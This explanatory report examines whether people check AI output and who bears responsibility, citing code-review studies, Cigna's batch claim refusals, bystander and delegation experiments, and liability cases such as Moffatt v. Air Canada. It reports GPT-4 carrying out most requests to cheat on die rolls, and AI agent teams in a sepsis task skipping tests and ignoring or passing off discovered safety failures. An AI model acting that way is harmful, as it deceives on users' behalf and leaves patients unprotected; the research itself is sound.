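Penalties for mistakes are a weak solution, because the insurer will not trace most of them. Suppose it traces one missed error in ten to the person responsible. Skipping a check lets an extra error through in 4% of claims, so a handler who skips the check is caught in 0.4% of claims. The penalty would have to exceed £5,000 to outweigh the £20 of time saved, and that is more than the error costs.

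This calculation assumes workers care only about pay and targets. Many people check their work out of professional pride or concern for the customer, so the size of the problem depends on how staff actually behave.

### A company that doubled its programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer.

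Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
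| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On these percentages, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number that received a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers as a group did more detailed work than before, but not enough to match the increase in pull requests.

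The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The incentive argument predicts this, since the company's target counted merged changes, not careful reviews. But an approval without comment does not prove that the review was careless, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so company policy caused part of the decline in human review.

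Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Nor were developers more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Supporters of the benefit view could reasonably argue that the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. However, the share of changes reverted can miss several kinds of harm:

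- *Unnoticed faults*: nobody reverts a change until someone discovers that it is wrong, which may take longer than the study lasted.
- *Faults that developers repair instead of undoing*: at the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.
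- *Severity*: a reverted change counts once, whether it misplaced a button or exposed customers' data.
- *Code that is hard to maintain*: it may work today but take longer to change next year.
- *Total harm*: the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, although their share of all changes did not increase. Customers are affected by the number of faults, not by the share.

Human review seems to have declined because there was more to review overall, not because reviewers were especially lenient with AI-written code. When the researchers compared changes by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

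The company had a public target of doubling output and gave its developers AI tools with no spending limits. The study did not include a similar company that had the tools but no target, so it cannot show how much of the decline in review came from AI and how much came from the pressure to double output.

The decline appears to extend beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes that used AI as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no trace of AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without AI, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that used it.

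Counting comments per line may exaggerate the decline, because reviewers have little to say about long stretches of routine code. Comments on changes without AI fell nearly as much, which again suggests that reviewers were short of time to review code of any kind. Some of those changes may also have involved AI that left no trace.

### More work without a target

Staff can have more checking to do even when nobody orders them to produce more. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a US technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, the researchers observed staff two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

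Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Engineers then had to review and correct these colleagues' AI-assisted code, coach them and finish their incomplete pull requests. Much of this work happened in chat threads or quick conversations at someone's desk, so a manager counting formal reviews would have missed it.

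People also sent prompts to AI during lunch or just before leaving, and kept several tasks running at once. As everyone got faster, they came to expect faster work from each other. One engineer had hoped to work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more". In the Korean survey, by contrast, workers mostly used the time they saved for leisure during working hours, so AI does not intensify work in every setting.

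These findings complicate the management view, because the company had not required employees to use AI and many enjoyed taking on more. But managers could still have noticed the extra reviewing and made time for it. In an interview with Laura Counts for Berkeley's business school, Ye said that constant task switching and too little rest can impair judgment and increase errors. This warning is plausible, but it is not a finding of the study, since the researchers did not report measuring errors.

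### Low-quality AI output passed between colleagues

When someone passes on AI output without checking it, the recipient has to check it. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, call such output "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks polished but is of little use. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, conducted their survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

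In the survey, 40% of full-time US desk workers believed they had received workslop in the past month (BetterUp, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop” — and how leaders can fix it*). Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received (The Decoder, *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*). About 40% of the workslop came from colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to their managers. Each incident took nearly two hours to deal with (Fortune, 2025).

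The incentive problem is the same as with the £20 check, except that the loss falls on a colleague. Suppose a claims handler saves half an hour by sending an unchecked AI report, and a colleague spends two hours sorting it out. The insurer loses an hour and a half of staff time, but the handler looks more productive and the colleague may look slow.

The figures are much less certain than the mechanism. Recipients were guessing that AI had written the material, and some of their colleagues may have sent equally bad work before AI existed. BetterUp also reports the sample as 1,004 people in one place and 1,150 in another.

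Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It*, call the problem "a failure of management", not of the technology. That may be right, but it also suits the sponsor, BetterUp. In its summary of the survey, BetterUp describes the remedies as leadership problems and then advertises its product as the solution.

Other companies have paid for surveys on the time people spend correcting AI output, wherever it comes from:

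- Workday, which sells business software with AI, found that about 37% of the time employees saved with AI went on rework, according to HR Dive. Only 14% of workers said they consistently came out ahead.
- Zapier, which sells tools for automating office work, surveyed more than 1,100 AI users at US companies. They spent an average of four and a half hours a week fixing AI output, though 92% said that AI made them more productive, ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports.
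- Zety, a résumé service, reported in 2026 that two-thirds of workers spent "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting errors from workslop, according to HR Dive. The phrase covers any amount of time, so the figure shows almost nothing about how much they lost.

If Workday's figure is right, someone who saves ten hours with AI still gains more than six after correcting its output. These surveys therefore also give some support to the view that AI is beneficial, though news reports present them mainly as evidence of waste. None of them measured the errors that people failed to correct.

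### Polish clerks who rarely changed the computer's result

Superficial checking of computer decisions is older than generative AI. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system scored each person on 24 pieces of information. Eight of these, including age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to options on a list. Job centres offered little to the third group, about 30% of the unemployed.

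Clerks could overrule the computer, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the system was useless in their daily work and 80% said it needed changing, so a low override rate does not necessarily mean that the computer was usually right. Clerks can follow a computer without trusting it, which supports the management view more than the idea that people are in awe of machines. The override rate may also understate clerks' influence, because they could affect the score by choosing one listed answer over another.

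The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that it breached the constitution because parliament, not the government, should have decided which data it used. The government then proposed a law to abolish it by December 2019. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, describes it as a computerised scoring system. It was not AI in the modern sense, and campaigners were able to publish its scoring rules.

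### Cigna's bulk review of insurance claims

The US health insurer Cigna has used a process called PxDx for more than a decade. Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors were signing refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that they had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. This adds up to about 100 hours of work, whereas spending twenty minutes on each claim would have taken 100,000 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases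 they had handled.

Cigna disputes this account. It said in a statement that it automatically paid 94% of the claims in the process, that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost procedures and that its doctors had no incentive to refuse claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document that sets out both sides' arguments, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that the doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

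Cigna's internal estimates show how a firm, not just its workers, can lack a reason to check. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than a full review of each claim would have cost. If a refusal is wrong, the patient may bear much of the cost, which the insurer's calculation would then leave out. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients and that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal.

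Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so mistakes could also stay hidden. One patient challenged the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test. If 10% of 300,000 refusals were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, appeals would reveal 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes. The number of successful appeals, like the share of code changes that developers revert, reflects only mistakes that somebody noticed and acted on.

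Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a congressional committee and regulators opened inquiries, according to Healthcare Dive. In March 2025, a federal court in California dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask for permission to sue as a class. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

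PxDx does not appear to be AI either. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica describes a system that learns from data. Cigna says that PxDx does not even involve algorithms, but matching codes against a list is a simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Both this case and the Polish one show that a rushed or fearful reviewer can approve the output of quite basic software. A language model that gives a fluent reason for each refusal might make approval even easier, though neither case is evidence of this.

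### How a firm could tell that review has become superficial

Most of the figures firms already collect are ambiguous evidence of whether staff check AI output. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim leaves no time to read a file, but an average of eight minutes could include breaks as well as careful reading. A low override rate may mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers are not checking it. Comments are better evidence of attention, but reviewers can write trivial ones if they know their manager is counting.

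He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. They also advise firms to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine. An insurer could do the same for claims, and also record the time staff spend informally correcting colleagues' work. It would need figures from before it introduced AI for comparison.

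None of this directly measures how many errors get through. To measure that, the insurer could have an experienced handler recheck a random sample of approved work, with plenty of time and without seeing the original decision. Errors are rare, so the sample would have to be large. In the letters example, the share that go out with an error rises from about 0.7% to 1.8% when reviewers' time is cut from ten minutes to five. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the insurer would need to recheck about 1,400 letters from before the change and 1,400 from after it.

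Planting known errors takes far less work. In the same example, the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 86% to 63%, and about 50 planted errors in each period would be enough to detect the fall. Before the letters reached customers, the insurer would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed. It would also have to base the planted errors on mistakes its software makes, since a reviewer who catches every planted spelling error may still miss a wrong policy date.

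## Whether people feel less responsible when AI shares in a decision

People cheat more when they hand a task to a machine than when they do it themselves, which suggests that they feel less responsible for the result. But when people imagine being part of a team that caused harm, they take more of the responsibility if their partner was an AI than if it was a colleague. Both findings can be true, because the first compares delegating a task with doing it oneself, while the second compares two kinds of partner after the harm is done.

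### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave three reasons why someone might not help when other people are present. Everyone shares the duty to act, so each person feels it less strongly. Everyone also shares any blame for doing nothing. And someone who can't see what the others are doing may assume that one of them has already called for help.

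To test this, they had students at New York University discuss personal problems over an intercom, each in a separate room. The other voices each student heard were recordings, and one of the speakers then seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening.

| Other listeners | Students | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report |
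|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Five listeners were therefore no more likely to get help for the victim than one listener alone, and they were slower. An insurer that adds checks to each claim could have the same problem if each checker relies on the others.

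The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, though the figures suggest they had. An employer is therefore unlikely to detect diffusion of responsibility by asking staff whether AI has made them less careful.

### Whether a machine can be a bystander

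Darley and Latané's three reasons do not all apply equally well to a machine. The imaginary claims handler can easily assume that the software has already checked the policy date. Blame is harder to share, because nobody can discipline software, although the handler can point to it or to the company that sold it. The handler's sense that the duty to act is shared may depend on whether they see the software as a colleague or a tool. People may see it as a bit of both, since Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people strongly regarded AI assistants as tools but still held them partly responsible, and gave them more credit than blame.

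A machine seems to affect people's sense of control only if it can act. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss. In the first, 123 people had to stop a growing shape before they lost points, either alone or with an artificial partner called Bobby that could also stop it. They felt less in control of the outcome when they worked with Bobby. The second experiment, with 102 people, found the same effect when Bobby could stop the shape, but not when it could only watch.

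Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome the *sense of agency*. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had 13 people steer a simulated aircraft away from other planes. With the least automation, participants chose a new heading, set it and activated it. The autopilot then took over these steps one at a time, until participants only watched. The more the autopilot did, the less strongly participants felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

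Participants also estimated the time between the command and its result. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the result, which is called *intentional binding*. In the flight simulator, the interval seemed longer as automation increased, which fits a weaker sense of agency. But with Bobby, it seemed shorter even though people said they felt less in control. The time estimates are therefore hard to interpret, so the direct ratings are more useful here.

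People who feel less in control may be right, as in the simulator, where they did less as the autopilot did more. Control is also different from responsibility. A handler may feel that the software made the decision but still accept that whoever signs a refusal must answer for it.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 people, on what people do when they can profit from a machine's dishonesty. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

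| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, following rules the participant wrote for each roll | About 75% |
| A program, trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program, given a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a program could still report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first experiment.

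Vague instructions make it easier for people to excuse their own cheating. To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to enter an explicit instruction to lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". A participant who sets a goal can ask for profit without saying how the program should get it, and so can tell themselves that they did not ask for a lie. The behavioural economist Agne Kajackaite made a similar point in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, saying that lying damages people's image of themselves but that nudging someone else to lie may damage it less. In a later experiment, one participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

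The 15% honesty rate is close to the roughly 14% that random choice would produce, because people set the goal on a dial with seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated chose the most profitable setting. Random choice among the six dishonest settings would give one in six, so people were not choosing at random. The dial probably does encourage cheating, but some of the gap in honesty between the dial and the training data may come from the dial's larger number of dishonest options.

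These experiments compare delegating a task with doing it oneself, so they do not show that the effect requires a machine delegate. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both an AI and a person, they did not clearly request more cheating from the AI than from the person on the die rolls. In a tax game, where hiding income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the person 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

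The AI and the people differed much more in how often they obeyed. GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, while people carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for complying. A manager who replaces a clerk with software may therefore remove someone who would have refused. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

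Köbis and colleagues measured cheating and inferred that people find it morally easier to cheat when they delegate. They also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people playing a game acted more in their group's interest when they delegated to artificial agents.

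### Sharing blame with an AI or a colleague

The main evidence against the idea that AI reduces responsibility comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. In the story, an internal audit blamed the team for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without revealing which member had caused it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100.

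In three of the studies, some or all participants imagined being on the team. The table shows how much responsibility they took.

| Study | Partner was a colleague | Partner was an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Study 3: loans people could not repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Study 4: discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

When participants judged another employee instead, they also gave that employee a larger share if the partner was an AI, by about 9 to 14 points. In one study, the effect was similar for a serious offence (falsifying customers' finances) and a minor one (mixing up file numbers).

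Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see AI as less autonomous. If software can only work within limits that others set, only the human partner could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy right after assigning responsibility, so some may have first decided whom to blame and then judged that person freer to act.

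Participants only imagined the situation, and accepting blame on a slider had no consequences for them, whereas a real loan officer might lose a bonus or a job. The researchers also did not preregister the studies. Preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses and analyses in advance, would have limited their freedom to choose among analyses after seeing the data.

The larger problem is that no participant in these studies worked alone. A loan officer working alone would have had no teammate to share the blame with, whereas participants with an AI partner gave it, on average, between 41 and 52 of the 100 points. They shared responsibility with the AI, but less than they would have with a colleague.

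The result might also change if people knew who had made the mistake. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money, and the person then decided to hack bank accounts. On average, participants rated the person's blame at 94 out of 100 and the AI's at 25. When a person gave the instruction and the AI decided to hack, participants blamed the AI more. If the insurer's records showed that the software had misread the policy date, the handler might therefore accept less of the blame.

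In an experiment with real money, people who shared a decision with a computer felt about as responsible and guilty as people who shared it with another person. Participants in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) chose between €10 each for themselves and a stranger, or €12 for themselves and €2 for the stranger. The unequal split went ahead only if both partners chose it. However, an earlier version of the study (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported that the type of partner strongly affected perceived responsibility, so the later result is not firm evidence that it has no effect.

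### Why the findings can both be true

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they compare AI with different alternatives.

| Study | What people did | Compared with | When researchers measured it | Result with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Supervised an autopilot | Doing more themselves | After the manoeuvres | Weaker feeling of having caused them |
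| Köbis and colleagues | Delegated a task | Doing it themselves | When giving instructions | More cheating |
| Köbis and colleagues | Delegated in ordinary language | Delegating to a person | When giving instructions | Little or no difference in requests to cheat |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Shared a decision | Sharing it with a person | After choosing, before the result | No difference in responsibility |
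| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagined sharing decisions | Sharing them with a person | After harm | More responsibility |

People seem to feel less responsible when they act with a machine than when they act alone, but not clearly less than when they act with another person. AI could therefore reduce people's sense of responsibility where it takes over part of one person's job, and perhaps increase it where it replaces a colleague.

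Whether people feel they caused an outcome may also depend on when the feeling is measured. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment in which people pressed a key to make a computer move a game character. Their time estimates showed no sign that they felt they had caused the movement. When asked directly afterwards, however, people who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused it. People who had pressed a general key, after which the computer chose the direction at random, mostly said they had not. Both groups were largely right, but the result suggests that people who give specific instructions are more likely to accept responsibility for the outcome.

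At an insurer, this could divide responsibility unfairly. A manager who sets the software a goal of "reducing payouts" never has to mention refusing a valid claim, and so has the same moral excuse as the people who set the dial. The handler takes a specific action by signing each refusal. The manager might then feel hardly responsible for a wrongful refusal, while the handler feels largely responsible. No study has tested this combination in a workplace.

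The same handler could also feel too little responsibility before a mistake and too much after it. They might skip a check because they assume the software has done it, then blame themselves when the refusal turns out to be wrong. Expecting blame can also cause the accountability anxiety that engineers at SoftHouse described, or lead people to reject good advice.

### Teams of AI agents that leave the checking to each other

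Teams made up only of AI agents can show a similar pattern. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents got more done than single agents but behaved less ethically. Some of the same researchers later compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026).

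In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one agent as project manager and eight that each wrote part of the code. The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To reach 95%, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharge the other 73 patients at $500 each, an average of $1,445 per patient.

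Teams tended to choose less safe options than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28, and according to the task description, a missed case was fatal. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

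The researchers had another AI read the agents' records to find out why. Teams using Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often and were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84% of the safety gap. This is a statistical association, and the AI had each program's results before it labelled the records, which may have influenced its labels.

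This could have happened without the agents feeling anything. Each had a narrow assignment, and users often want agents to keep to their assignments, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can cause problems. But if every agent does only its own part, there may be nobody checking the combined work.

In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's code, with and without a focus on safety, giving them a group chat, and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. None of these reliably closed the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the code, worked better, though not with every model. The most reliable solution combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. The safety lead was in a similar position to the student in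 Darley and Latané's experiment who believed that nobody else could hear the seizure.

The evidence is weaker outside the sepsis task. When agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams were again less safe than single agents, but differences in checking clearly explained the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, though it had the largest on the sepsis task. The researchers tested only Claude models, and every agent in a team used the same model.

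A firm that deploys agent teams therefore cannot rely on tests of a single agent, or assume that a better model will make a safer team. Suppose the insurer replaces its software with four agents. One reads the file, one checks the policy, one decides and one writes to the claimant. If the first agent misreads a date, the other three could do their own parts correctly and still pass the error on. The insurer would need to test the whole process on claims with known answers, and assign one agent or employee to check the final decision against the file.

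Some firms will find this harder because their agents come from different suppliers. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on a law journal's blog that the liability rules now being drafted are already outdated for such arrangements. Staff who supervise a team of agents may also check less if they believe the agents check each other.

### An experiment with real claims

To find out whether AI makes employees feel less responsible, researchers would need to compare it with both working alone and working with a colleague, when something real is at stake. The insurer could randomly assign its handlers to five groups:

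- One group decides claims alone.
- Two groups decide each claim jointly, one with a colleague and the other with software.
- Two groups give general instructions and leave the decisions to a colleague or to software.

After each batch of claims, before anyone knows of a mistake, the handlers would rate their own responsibility and their partner's on separate scales, so that a handler could hold both fully responsible, or neither. Nyilasy's sliders did not allow this. The insurer would also record how often the handlers opened the files, because people may not realise that a partner has made them less careful.

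Experienced staff would then recheck the claims. When they found a wrongful refusal, the insurer would pay the claimant, tell the handler and count the mistake in the handler's appraisal as usual. The handler would then rate responsibility again.

The experiment would need about 75 handlers per group who had made such a mistake to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Nyilasy's fourth study. If only one in three handlers made such a mistake during the experiment, each of the five groups would need about 225 handlers, or 1,125 in total, so several insurers might have to take part.

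The table shows one possible set of results for the groups that work alone or decide jointly.

| | Alone | With a colleague | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility before a mistake (0–100) | 85 | 65 | 65 |
| Own responsibility after a mistake (0–100) | 85 | 55 | 75 |
| Files opened | 90% | 70% | 70% |

These figures would support both sides. Handlers using software would feel less responsible and check less than handlers working alone, but they would accept more blame afterwards than handlers working with a colleague. If they still opened 90% of files despite feeling less responsible, the insurer would have less reason to worry about its decisions, but the handlers might still be taking blame for the software's mistakes.

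## Who is held responsible when AI-assisted work goes wrong

In the best-known cases of AI-assisted work going wrong, the organisation that used the AI has usually had to pay, regardless of how responsible its staff felt. Courts have punished individuals mainly when they signed the work or were at the controls. Few such cases involve anyone other than lawyers, and an important one is still undecided.

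Being responsible for a mistake can mean owing compensation, deserving blame, or having a duty to explain the mistake and prevent the next one. Suppose the claims handler approves a wrongful refusal and the claimant loses £3,000. The insurer can owe the money even if nobody deserves blame, so compensating the claimant does not always close a responsibility gap.

### Three positions on who should answer

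In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias considers this unfair when neither could have predicted the machine's behaviour, as can happen with a machine that learns. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the gap as growing because people have less and less direct control over what computers do.

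However, people can be to blame for a harm they did not predict in detail. An insurer cannot know which of next month's claims its software will misread, but testing it on old claims can show that it misreads about 5 in every 100. If the insurer then lets the software refuse claims unchecked, it has knowingly taken a risk with other people's money. A gap in responsibility remains only where careful testing would have given no warning.

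Elish (2019) worries in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a worker with little control can absorb the blame. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. It can happen by accident or by design. The *Observer* column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

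An Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on a phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

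Elish's supporters can point out that Uber gave one person the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge says people cannot do well for long. But the case also supports the best reply to Elish, that the nearest worker is sometimes at fault. The driver was supposed to watch the road and could easily have put down the phone. Famous accidents also show that the nearest worker can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

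Others hold that the deployer is always answerable and that talk of responsibility gaps is an excuse. They argue that the deployer chose the AI, profits from it, and can test it, insure against its mistakes or switch it off. Employers already answer for mistakes their staff make at work, so they should not escape responsibility by replacing staff with software. Sophie Cotsis, a New South Wales government minister, took this position on a work safety bill. Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* quotes her as saying that if businesses delegate tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact".

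This rule can be too lenient on others. A deployer may be unable to discover a defect that its supplier hid, and a supplier that never pays has less reason to fix its product. The rule also does not settle who inside the organisation should take the blame, so an insurer could compensate the claimant and then dismiss the handler.

### An airline that disowned its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused a refund. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading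 words".

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

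The decision is well known but fairly narrow. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The case also does not test Matthias's argument, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and Rivers did not have to consider whether anyone could have predicted its answer. Business Law Today calls the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but notes that it is not a court decision. In an email to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

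### Whether a vendor answers for hiring decisions

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was turned down for all of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023, Mobley sued Workday but not the employers, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that US discrimination laws did not cover it, because it only supplied software.

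Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on that basis. According to Mobley, employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, which they would normally do themselves. Lin found nothing in the law that distinguished between delegating this task to software and to a person.

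Lin also described an imaginary vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not liable either, nobody seems to be. This gap differs from the one Matthias describes, because the vendor knows what its tool does. The gap comes from a narrow reading of the law, so a court can close it by reading the law more broadly.

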